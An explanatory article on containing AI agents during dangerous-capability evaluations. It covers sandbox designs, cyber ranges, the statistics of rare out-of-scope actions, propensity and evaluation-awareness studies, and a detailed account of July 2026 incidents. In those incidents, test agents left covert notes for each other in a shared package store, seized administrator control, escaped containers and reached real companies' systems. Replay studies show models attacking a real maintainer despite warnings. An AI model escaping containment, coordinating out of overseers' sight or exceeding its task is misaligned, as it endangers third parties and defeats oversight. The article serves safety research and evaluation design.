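# Designing containment for AI evaluations on the assumption that the model will try to escape

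## What is an evaluation sandbox, and what is it meant to contain?

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which testers let an AI model run commands, so that the effects stay inside the environment. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations use sandboxes to learn what a model can do, often before its release. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A few years ago, evaluations of language models were mostly question and answer, and testers could mark the answers without special precautions. Testing agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line, requires precautions because a real computer has to carry out the commands they produce.

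Software engineers have mature methods for confining untrusted programs, but AI agents are harder to confine. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published when it released its own sandboxing software, gives two reasons. Testers want an agent to work with arbitrary systems over many steps, and they cannot easily predict which tools it will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue aims that nobody gave it. The sandbox still has to contain something for the agent to work with, because an empty one would be safe but could not measure what the agent can do.

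### From the prompt to the score

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on its developer's or the tester's servers, and produces text. A separate program, the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools and passes on its commands. AISI's harness is part of Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI released as open source in May 2024. Inspect also runs outside the sandbox and sends in commands as the model requests them. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has built its own testing platform on Inspect.

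Every evaluation in AISI's Inspect has a dataset of prompts with expected answers, a solver that produces an answer (a single call to the model, or a full agent), and a scorer that marks it. In a small example from *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, the model must say whether the current directory holds a file named bar.txt. Inspect starts a fresh sandbox and copies a file of that name into it. It then sends the model the question and a description of a tool that lists files. The model asks to use the tool. Inspect runs the listing command inside the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then answers. The scorer checks whether the answer contains "Yes", and Inspect deletes the sandbox and keeps a log.

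In that run, only the listing command ran inside the sandbox. The code for the tool, the harness and the scorer ran outside it. An agent with an offline sandbox can therefore still reach the internet. If the tester also gives the model a web-search tool, the search runs outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. In *Isolation Levels*, a page of its platform's documentation, METR advises testers to treat giving the model any such tool that runs on the model provider's servers as giving it network access.

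Each attempt at a task is called a trial, or run. Testers do many runs because a model's behavior varies between attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome, both of which a grader can examine. The transcript is the complete record of the run: the commands, their results, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers). The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

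### Containers, virtual machines and the network

Sandboxes differ in how firmly they separate the agent from the machine underneath. Much of the difference depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which programs reach memory, disks and the network. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. Programs in a container see their own files and processes but share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let them escape. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it runs its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Docker's *Isolation layers* draws this contrast between ordinary containers and the small virtual machines in which the company now runs coding agents.

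Some sandboxes fall between a container and a virtual machine. METR, for example, can run a container on gVisor, a program that handles the container's requests with its own imitation kernel, so an attack written for the host's kernel reaches the imitation instead. AISI offers containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. It also warns testers in its documentation not to rely on confining an agent to an ordinary user account inside a container, because a capable model may gain administrator rights there.

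AISI classifies isolation along three axes: separation from the host, tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can run code at all), and network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host well but doesn't protect people on the internet. AISI was using virtual machines in July 2026 when agents under test acted against real people on the public internet.

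The main network question is how much outbound access to allow, meaning how freely a sandbox can send traffic to other systems, including the internet. Testers can allow none, all or something in between. Many tasks need extra software, and OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident at the AI platform Hugging Face describes how the company used to supply it. Each run had its own container, which fetched software packages from an internal store and did not need to contact public sites directly. The store was a shared service, a system that many sandboxes can reach. OpenAI also gave many runs the same credentials for it (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a person or program has the right to use a system). This arrangement cut direct contact with the outside, but it also created a point of contact between separate runs.

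### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Containment matters most in cybersecurity evaluations because the tester instructs the agent to break into computer systems. The usual format is capture-the-flag, borrowed from the training of human security experts. The tester gives the agent a fictional scenario and hides some secret text, the flag, on another machine in the test network. The agent has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by whatever method it finds.

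*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks of this kind, built from real vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws that an attacker can use. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and asks it to turn that flaw into a working attack. The flag is newly generated for each environment and lies outside the area where the agent has permission to work, so capturing it shows that the agent got through, but not which flaw it used. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one under test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second AI agent read each successful transcript and decide whether the attack used the intended flaw. They checked two such judges against human experts on 58 transcripts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

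These runs are much longer than the file-listing example. With GPT-5.5, they averaged about 375 model calls per task, within a two-hour limit.

A capture-the-flag task tests a few skills in isolation. Real attacks chain many steps across many machines, so to test for them, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that imitate an organisation's systems. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI moved towards ranges because the older tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders use. One AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. A single flag at the end would give the same score to an agent that completed 30 steps and one that completed none, so *How Inference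 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and measures progress along them. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result applies to weakly defended networks.

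### Why testers switch safeguards off

A released model comes with safeguards, the filters and instructions that limit what it will do for the public. Testers of dangerous capabilities often remove the filters to measure the most that the model can do. *ExploitGym* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks by the intended route with the filters off, but none with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. That result measures the filters, so it wouldn't tell a tester what a user who got around them could achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic say they use unfiltered results to decide what protection a model needs before release.

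A model can still refuse tasks because of its training after the filters are removed. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the *ExploitGym* tasks on safety grounds. Developers also have "helpful-only" versions without that safety training, but these are separate models, and Anthropic tests them only sometimes.

Internet access is a separate choice. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run without a connection. AISI deliberately allowed one in its cyber ranges, explaining in its *Incident Report* (2026) that a capable human attacker would have one and that the agents needed to download tools. As with the filters, removing something an attacker would have may make the score too low.

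Both choices increase reliance on containment, which covers everything that limits what an agent under test can affect: the sandbox, the network rules, the credentials, the monitoring and the means of shutting a run down. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found in its tests. The tests deliberately ran without these safeguards.

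### What the sandbox has to protect

The most obvious risk is to the tester's own host machine, the internal network behind it, and any credentials within reach. Small conveniences can undo the isolation. For example, if a tester lets a container write to a folder on the host, a malicious agent could alter the configuration files there and give later runs more privileges than anyone intended. Inspect blocks such folders unless the tester overrides the block. Credentials are simpler to protect. As Anthropic states in *How we contain Claude across products*, an agent cannot steal them from the sandbox if they were never in it.

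A sandbox with outbound access puts third parties at risk. In a cyber evaluation, the agent is instructed to attack, and the boundary of the test network separates fictional targets from real ones. The agent may not be able to tell them apart. Designers deliberately fill test networks with realistic detail, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists.

The sandbox also has to isolate runs from one another. Inspect gives every sample in a dataset its own sandbox, and METR's sandboxes cannot reach other evaluations. This isolation is partly for safety, since agents that can leave things for each other can build on each other's work. It also helps keep scores accurate. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials, which made the scores too high.

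That last case is part of a wider concern, the validity of the measurement, which would be a reason to want a good sandbox even for a tester who didn't care about security. Anthropic has also seen a Claude model work out which published test it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Nobody outside the test was harmed, but a score obtained this way is little evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure.

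### Three different failures

In 2026, AI agents reached things they should not have reached in at least three ways, but press reports tend to use one word for all of them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, in Infosecurity Magazine, grouped the earlier cases at OpenAI and Anthropic as "sandbox breakouts and agents reaching the open internet". An invented example can show how the three ways differ. Suppose a tester asks an agent how many eggs a collection of forty recipes calls for, and keeps the answer sheet on the host machine, outside the sandbox.

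The agent might find a flaw in the isolation software, use it to read the host's disk, and copy the total from the answer sheet. This is a sandbox escape in the strict sense: an agent breaks through a technical barrier that was meant to hold it. An escape attempt is any effort to do this, whether or not it succeeds. The hardest flaw to guard against is a zero-day, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. OpenAI's models used one in July 2026.

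Or the agent might get out without breaking any barrier, because somebody left a path open by mistake. Suppose the tester intends the sandbox to be offline, and tells the agent that it is, but configures it wrongly. The agent tries a cooking website, the page loads, and the total is on it. The mistake can be very small. Inspect's automatic configuration for Docker containers switches the network off, but a tester who supplies a custom configuration replaces all of it, including that setting, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. A misconfiguration also led to incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported from tests run by Irregular, an outside testing company, though neither has published the exact setting at fault.

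In the remaining case, the agent misuses access it was meant to have. The tester gives the agent internet access to download a table of kitchen measures, but the agent instead joins a cooking forum under a made-up name and persuades the members to do the counting. The connection works as the tester set it up. AISI's incident of July 2026 was of this sort, and the institute said explicitly that no agent had escaped its sandbox. Such misuse is an out-of-scope action, meaning one beyond the assigned task, and it can occur whether or not a barrier fails.

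These cases need different remedies. Better isolation software would have prevented the host's disk from being read, but it would not have helped with the forum. Checking every route to the internet before the run would have caught the open path, but it cannot reveal unknown flaws. Where the access was deliberate, the tester has to grant less of it, say what it is for, or watch how the agent uses it.

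The cases also support different conclusions about the model. An agent that has been told it is offline may mistake a real website for part of the exercise, and Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in that reading, and it grants that no perfectly sharp line divides the two. One chain of events can also combine misused access with a broken barrier. OpenAI's agents first used credentials OpenAI had given them to leave notes for each other in the package store, without exploiting any flaw. Later agents broke through the same store to the internet.

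## Why assume an escape attempt instead of estimating its likelihood?

Before the incidents of July 2026, AISI and OpenAI decided how tightly to confine a model partly by judging what it was likely to do. AISI gave agents in its cyber ranges open internet access because it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It has since admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its prompts also did not forbid agents from deceiving people online. AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training, which is meant to make them respect limits, needed that instruction. OpenAI says its former controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

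The premise in both cases was that controls should match a propensity estimate, meaning a measured or judged likelihood that a model will attempt a given kind of act. That is reasonable for most risks, especially when every restriction removes something the test needs. But the estimate applies only to a particular model at a particular time. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. An estimate made even a year earlier would have been about much weaker agents.

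AISI now says that evaluations should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and that testers should limit in advance how far such an attempt could go. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. OpenAI is designing its research systems on the broader assumption that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised, possibly through an unknown flaw. This also covers failures unrelated to a model's intentions. Under either assumption, testers can no longer justify omitting a barrier by saying the model probably won't test it.

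AISI acted on the assumption of an escape attempt before it had finished investigating why its agents misbehaved. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, changed its network controls, monitoring and test design, and was ready to resume most evaluation work at the start of October. It published its study of the model's motives three weeks later.

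Evaluation designers can assume an escape attempt without predicting one, just as an architect assumes a fire when deciding where the exits go, although most buildings never burn down.

### An old idea in computer security

The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and needs to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the data could leak, some of them obscure, without trying to judge whether the owner was honest. For example, the program might encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read the pattern. Lampson called the machine's load a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

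One of Lampson's rules for confinement is that if a confined program can call an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. The rule applies to OpenAI's package store in the events of 2026, since every container could call the store and the store could reach the internet.

Early papers on confining AI added the possibility that the confined program might outwit its keepers. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to isolate an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and ways to shape its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, in part because it could influence the people who read its answers. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy addressed a situation closer to the present one, although the machines they discussed were still hypothetical.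 They argued that careful developers would want to test a very capable system before using it, but that the test itself might be unsafe. They therefore asked how to build a container that would hold a system whose motives and abilities the testers did not know.

Network security reached a similar position from experience with human attackers. Organisations used to guard the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. The US standards agency NIST described the alternative, zero trust, in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). Defenders assume that an attacker is already inside and check each access request, wherever in the network it comes from. Security engineers call this "assume breach". In an evaluation, it means treating the agent's commands as if an intruder had typed them.

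### What a small rate means over many runs

Evaluators do thousands of runs, so even with a low propensity estimate for each run, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action can be high. Suppose that each run has the same chance *p* of containing such an action, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* runs contains one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

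When Anthropic first searched its cyber evaluations for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, it found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. At that rate, a programme of 50,000 runs has about an 88% chance of containing at least one affected run, and the chance passes 50% after roughly 16,000 runs. AISI found a far higher rate of out-of-scope actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such run passes 50% after nine runs.

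A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a tester does 1,000 runs and sees no out-of-scope action, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would produce 1,000 clean runs about one time in twenty. (The usual shortcut for finding the highest rate not ruled out with 95% confidence is to divide three by the number of clean runs.) If the tester wants at most a 1% chance of an out-of-scope action across a programme of 50,000 runs, the rate must be below about one in five million. Showing that by testing alone would take about 15 million clean runs. Developers do produce that many transcripts, but all of them would have to come from the model and setup in question, and a new model arrives every few months.

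All of this is only an illustration, because the inputs are poor. The figures count out-of-scope actions and don't measure how often agents break out of a sandbox, because the internet connection was already open in the affected runs.

Anthropic's figure is also a lower bound. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not measure propensity, because the wider set included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, along with training runs and other logs, and much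 of it gave the model little occasion to attack anyone.

AISI's 8% has a different fault because it combines results from seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, were affected for Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the only other affected run, out of 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, but by the shortcut above, that cannot rule out a rate of nearly 7%.

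The formula itself fails when runs influence each other. In AISI's incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents also shared discoveries. If ten runs are affected, some may have gone wrong only because of what an earlier agent left behind, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. Affected runs will tend to cluster, so a tester may see many clean runs and then several affected ones close together. Agents that pass on partial findings may also achieve something together that none would have achieved alone, and a rate measured on isolated runs doesn't account for that.

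Even a long list of incidents does not show how often they occur. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had gathered 44 incidents by May 2026, two months before the events at OpenAI and AISI. Such a list is good evidence that the problem recurs. To estimate a probability from it, a tester would also need to know how many runs the incidents came from, what access the agents had, and how many cases nobody noticed.

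### How far the estimate moves with the setup

Testers can try to measure a model's propensity to misbehave directly instead of waiting for incidents. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts the usual capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, with alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether it will misbehave. The results so far depend heavily on details of the setup that are unrelated to the model's weights.

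After its own incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on *ExploitGym*. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that a released model receives) than with the generic prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report does not give the starting rate. If it were 10%, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.1%, and 1,000 runs would still have a 63% chance of at least one attempt. The lower rate is also a poor guide for designing a test environment, because it describes the product, and capability tests deliberately run without the product's protections.

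The likelihood of an escape attempt also depends on the task. OpenAI found that its agents could become more likely to join the July attack as their task got harder and they spent longer reasoning about it. An estimate based on short, solvable tasks would have missed this increase.

AISI examined its own incident by replaying it. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The software's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, was a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from the point where the model was about to submit its code. Long runs overflow a model's working memory, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers added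 up to 16 clarifications to that summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model, with no internet access, simulated the results of Mythos 5's commands so that they couldn't affect anyone.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

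The researchers also stopped the model and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when they let it resume the task. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 frequently did the same. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models. So asking a model what it would do or whether an act is acceptable, though the easiest way to estimate propensity, is a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task.

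Järviniemi and colleagues then ran a broader evaluation to see whether the behaviour was limited to that incident. Each of its 100 invented scenarios is a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts have failed. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' chains of thought to see why models sometimes held back.

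| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
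| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly did so because it expected the attack to fail. GPT-5.5 might well have gone further if the attack had been easier, as it would be for a more capable successor. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model wrote so much that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

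The results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 also depended heavily on where the test began. Both had attack rates at or near zero in the 100 scenarios, so a tester who had seen only those results would have called them safe. Yet both often continued the attack in the replays, where it was already under way and the model didn't have to think of it. The replays also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the two measures are not identical.

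AISI had developed the scenarios to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of samples, against 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The instructions listed certain parts of a network as in scope and did not mention the public internet. The researchers then added one line, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks with effects outside the exercise fell from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49. These samples came from the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, so neither rate is typical. The drop is large for a one-sentence change, but 4 of 49 is still far too many for a tester to rely on that sentence alone.

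A default setting in the harness also mattered. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. No human was present, so the harness sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its chain of thought that the message was automatic. That reply is the default in a widely used agent that comes with Inspect. Its designers presumably wanted to keep a stalled agent moving and had no reason to see the reply as granting permission.

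Because so many factors influence the results, different testers can rank the same models differently. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that, in the company's own alignment evaluations, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI's simulations ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results may be correct for the situations tested, since OpenAI was summarising a range of evaluations and AISI was looking at one kind of attack with the safeguards off. But a tester choosing network rules for a new cyber evaluation cannot tell from these results which ranking will apply. OpenAI partly acknowledged this problem when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

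### Models that suspect a test

In all the propensity studies above, the model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which better statistics cannot fix. AISI's researchers separate two forms of this problem because they distort the estimate in opposite directions.

Simulation awareness means that the model thinks its surroundings are not real. A model may then do things it would avoid if it thought real people were at risk, in which case the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have driven some of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour.

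Evaluation awareness means that the model suspects it is being tested. It may then behave better than usual, in which case the test understates the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, and they also attacked least. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the fall from 60% to nearly zero reflects better alignment or a better ability to recognize tests. AISI had noted the same limitation in its earlier work on whether models would sabotage safety research.

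Reading a model's chain of thought can't rule out that it suspects a test, because it may not write the suspicion down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic, using tools that read a model's internal activity, found that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used such tools to score whether awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the share of transcripts scoring above the threshold rose to 43%, from 36% or less in the three earlier models that Anthropic compared. Cheema also criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how far, which readers would need in order to correct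 the headline results.

The July incident is strong evidence that simulation awareness does not excuse the bad results. A model that attacks only when it believes that nobody is real can still attack a real person, as Mythos 5 did while stating that the person was part of the exercise. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign of planted bait, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Models also make this mistake outside tests. OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

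Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, but it means propensity tests give better evidence of danger than of safety. A high rate of bad behaviour shows that a model will misbehave under conditions that could recur. A low rate may mean that the model is well behaved, recognised the test, or found the attack too difficult. To justify weaker containment, a tester needs a trustworthy upper limit on the rate, which these tests are worst at providing.

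### The case for continuing to estimate

Propensity studies are still worth doing because they inform more than containment, most obviously training. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for its incident and found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure had become more frequent during one training run. It also found tasks that had rewarded such behaviour. It now plans thresholds at which staff must intervene during training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a related cause for Mythos 5's bad arguments. They think training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they call their evidence indirect because they could not see how Anthropic trained the model. A perfect sandbox would not have revealed either problem, and a model with these habits would have carried them into every later use.

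Estimates matter even more for release decisions. A tester can put a model in a sealed environment with invented data, but a customer wants it to work on real files with real credentials, so safety depends more on the model's own dispositions. Estimates of capability matter too. OpenAI concluded from its testing that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety policy. That finding triggered a requirement for protections against misuse and against unauthorised acts by the model itself, both during development and before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system, so an estimate made just before release may come too late to protect the people running the tests.

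The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* takes a position between the two premises. It argues that pre-deployment evaluation is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control, and it proposes relying more on staged release, live monitoring and incident response. Part of its evidence is that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only once Anthropic was using the model internally, after a 24-hour alignment review.

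Estimates also help testers decide where to put their money and effort. Strict containment takes money and time and makes tests less realistic, so nobody can use the strongest form for every run. OpenAI is raising the baseline for all its research systems and adding further protection for "higher-risk workloads", so somebody still has to judge which workloads those are. AISI's experiment with the extra line of instructions also helps with these decisions, because it found that a measure requiring almost no effort removed most of the attacks in the worst scenarios.

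### Whether the two premises conflict

The expected harm from a set of runs is roughly *n* × *p* × *q* × *h*, where *n* is the number of runs, *p* the chance that the model attempts something out of scope in a run, *q* the chance that the attempt gets past the containment, and *h* the harm if it does. A tester who relies on an estimate of *p* can accept a high *q* if *p* seems small enough, whereas one who assumes an escape attempt chooses *q* and *h* as if *p* were 1.

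The reason to assume an attempt is that *p* is by far the least certain of these quantities. Mythos 5's rate in AISI's cyber range was almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. The two figures come from different models, tasks and kinds of access, so the ratio does not measure a change. But it does indicate how wrong a tester could be in applying a rate from one setting to another. If the estimate of *p* is too low by a factor of 1,000, so is the estimate of harm.

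Setting *p* to 1 still leaves testers to estimate *q*, which they can also misjudge, as OpenAI did with its package store. But they can lower *q* by removing a network route or a credential, and they can test the containment by having people and AI models attack it. They can do little about *p* beyond writing better instructions, and the model under test may be the first of its kind.

Estimating the likelihood of an escape attempt and assuming one mostly serve different purposes. A propensity estimate helps a developer decide what to train, what to release and which runs deserve the most protection. Assuming an attempt is a rule for designing the environment once the developer has decided to do a run. Even the propensity studies depend on this rule, since AISI could safely replay an attack by Mythos 5 only because it had cut the model off from the internet and simulated everything the model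 touched.

Assuming an escape attempt conflicts with estimating its likelihood when a tester wants to use a good result as a reason to remove a barrier. The best case for removing one is Opus 5.5, which made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 simulated runs and usually gave the right reasons for holding back. This result is a good reason to prefer Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5 for unsupervised work, but a poor reason to give it open internet access in the next cyber evaluation. It might have been enough on the old premise. However, 300 clean runs cannot rule out a 1% rate of attempts, even if the model never suspected a test and the runs were fully independent, which they were not, because each scenario appeared three times. At 1%, a batch of 122 runs like AISI's would have about a 70% chance of at least one attack on somebody outside the exercise.

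## What happened when OpenAI's models left their test environment in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had intended the agents to work offline, each on its own task from *ExploitGym*, and no task called for an attack on a real company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained for persistence and teamwork among agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with its cyber filters off, played a smaller part.

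### One store behind many sandboxes

OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately from the container itself. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache with centrally enforced rules. Agents relied on the internal package store for software. OpenAI meant these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and visits to prohibited sites, and to let staff trace what a model did on the network.

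The store needed an internet connection to fetch packages, so a sandbox with no direct internet access was still connected to a machine that had it. Agents could also write to the store and read what other agents had written, although OpenAI had given them access only to install software.

### The first message board

The events began during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. It tried to make a shared store fetch them, failed, and left a file in the store. On May 12, another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note there asking any agent that found the file to upload it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

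By May 26, agents had got the store to send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, other agents went through the web cache, which OpenAI had deliberately provided for looking things up. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site, so the cache had let them make changes on another company's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

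On June 26, agents in an *ExploitGym* evaluation gained administrator control of the store. They kept it for more than a week, set up their own accounts and ran commands on the store's machine. This ended late on July 4, when the agents' own traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

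OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 and had a new one running early the next day. It removed the shared credentials from new runs, closed the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the message board. At first the new limits seemed to work, since the store blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

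The rebuild closed the known flaws, but it left the store connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, so one more unknown flaw would be enough to let agents reach the internet again. The new store was empty, but the agents using it already tended to look for each other, because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first board. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

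### Back on the internet

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI restarted with tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

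Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the new store went live, one of these agents reached a public bug-tracking page. That afternoon, agents began leaving each other messages again, using a new method. Late in the evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started what became the main board. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

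On July 9 two agents, working separately, escaped their containers and took control of the virtual machine around them. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent had full control of the machine it was running on. The controls covered only direct connections, however. The agent still had access to the store and found a way to reach the internet through it.

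The agents also gained access to machines and storage outside OpenAI. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for a related cybersecurity benchmark. Modal says its platform's isolation held. The application gave the agents a computer with more flexible internet access. OpenAI's network rules could restrict the agents' path to that computer but not where the computer connected. On another service, which OpenAI does not name, the agents used a stranger's exposed credentials to store files for later use.

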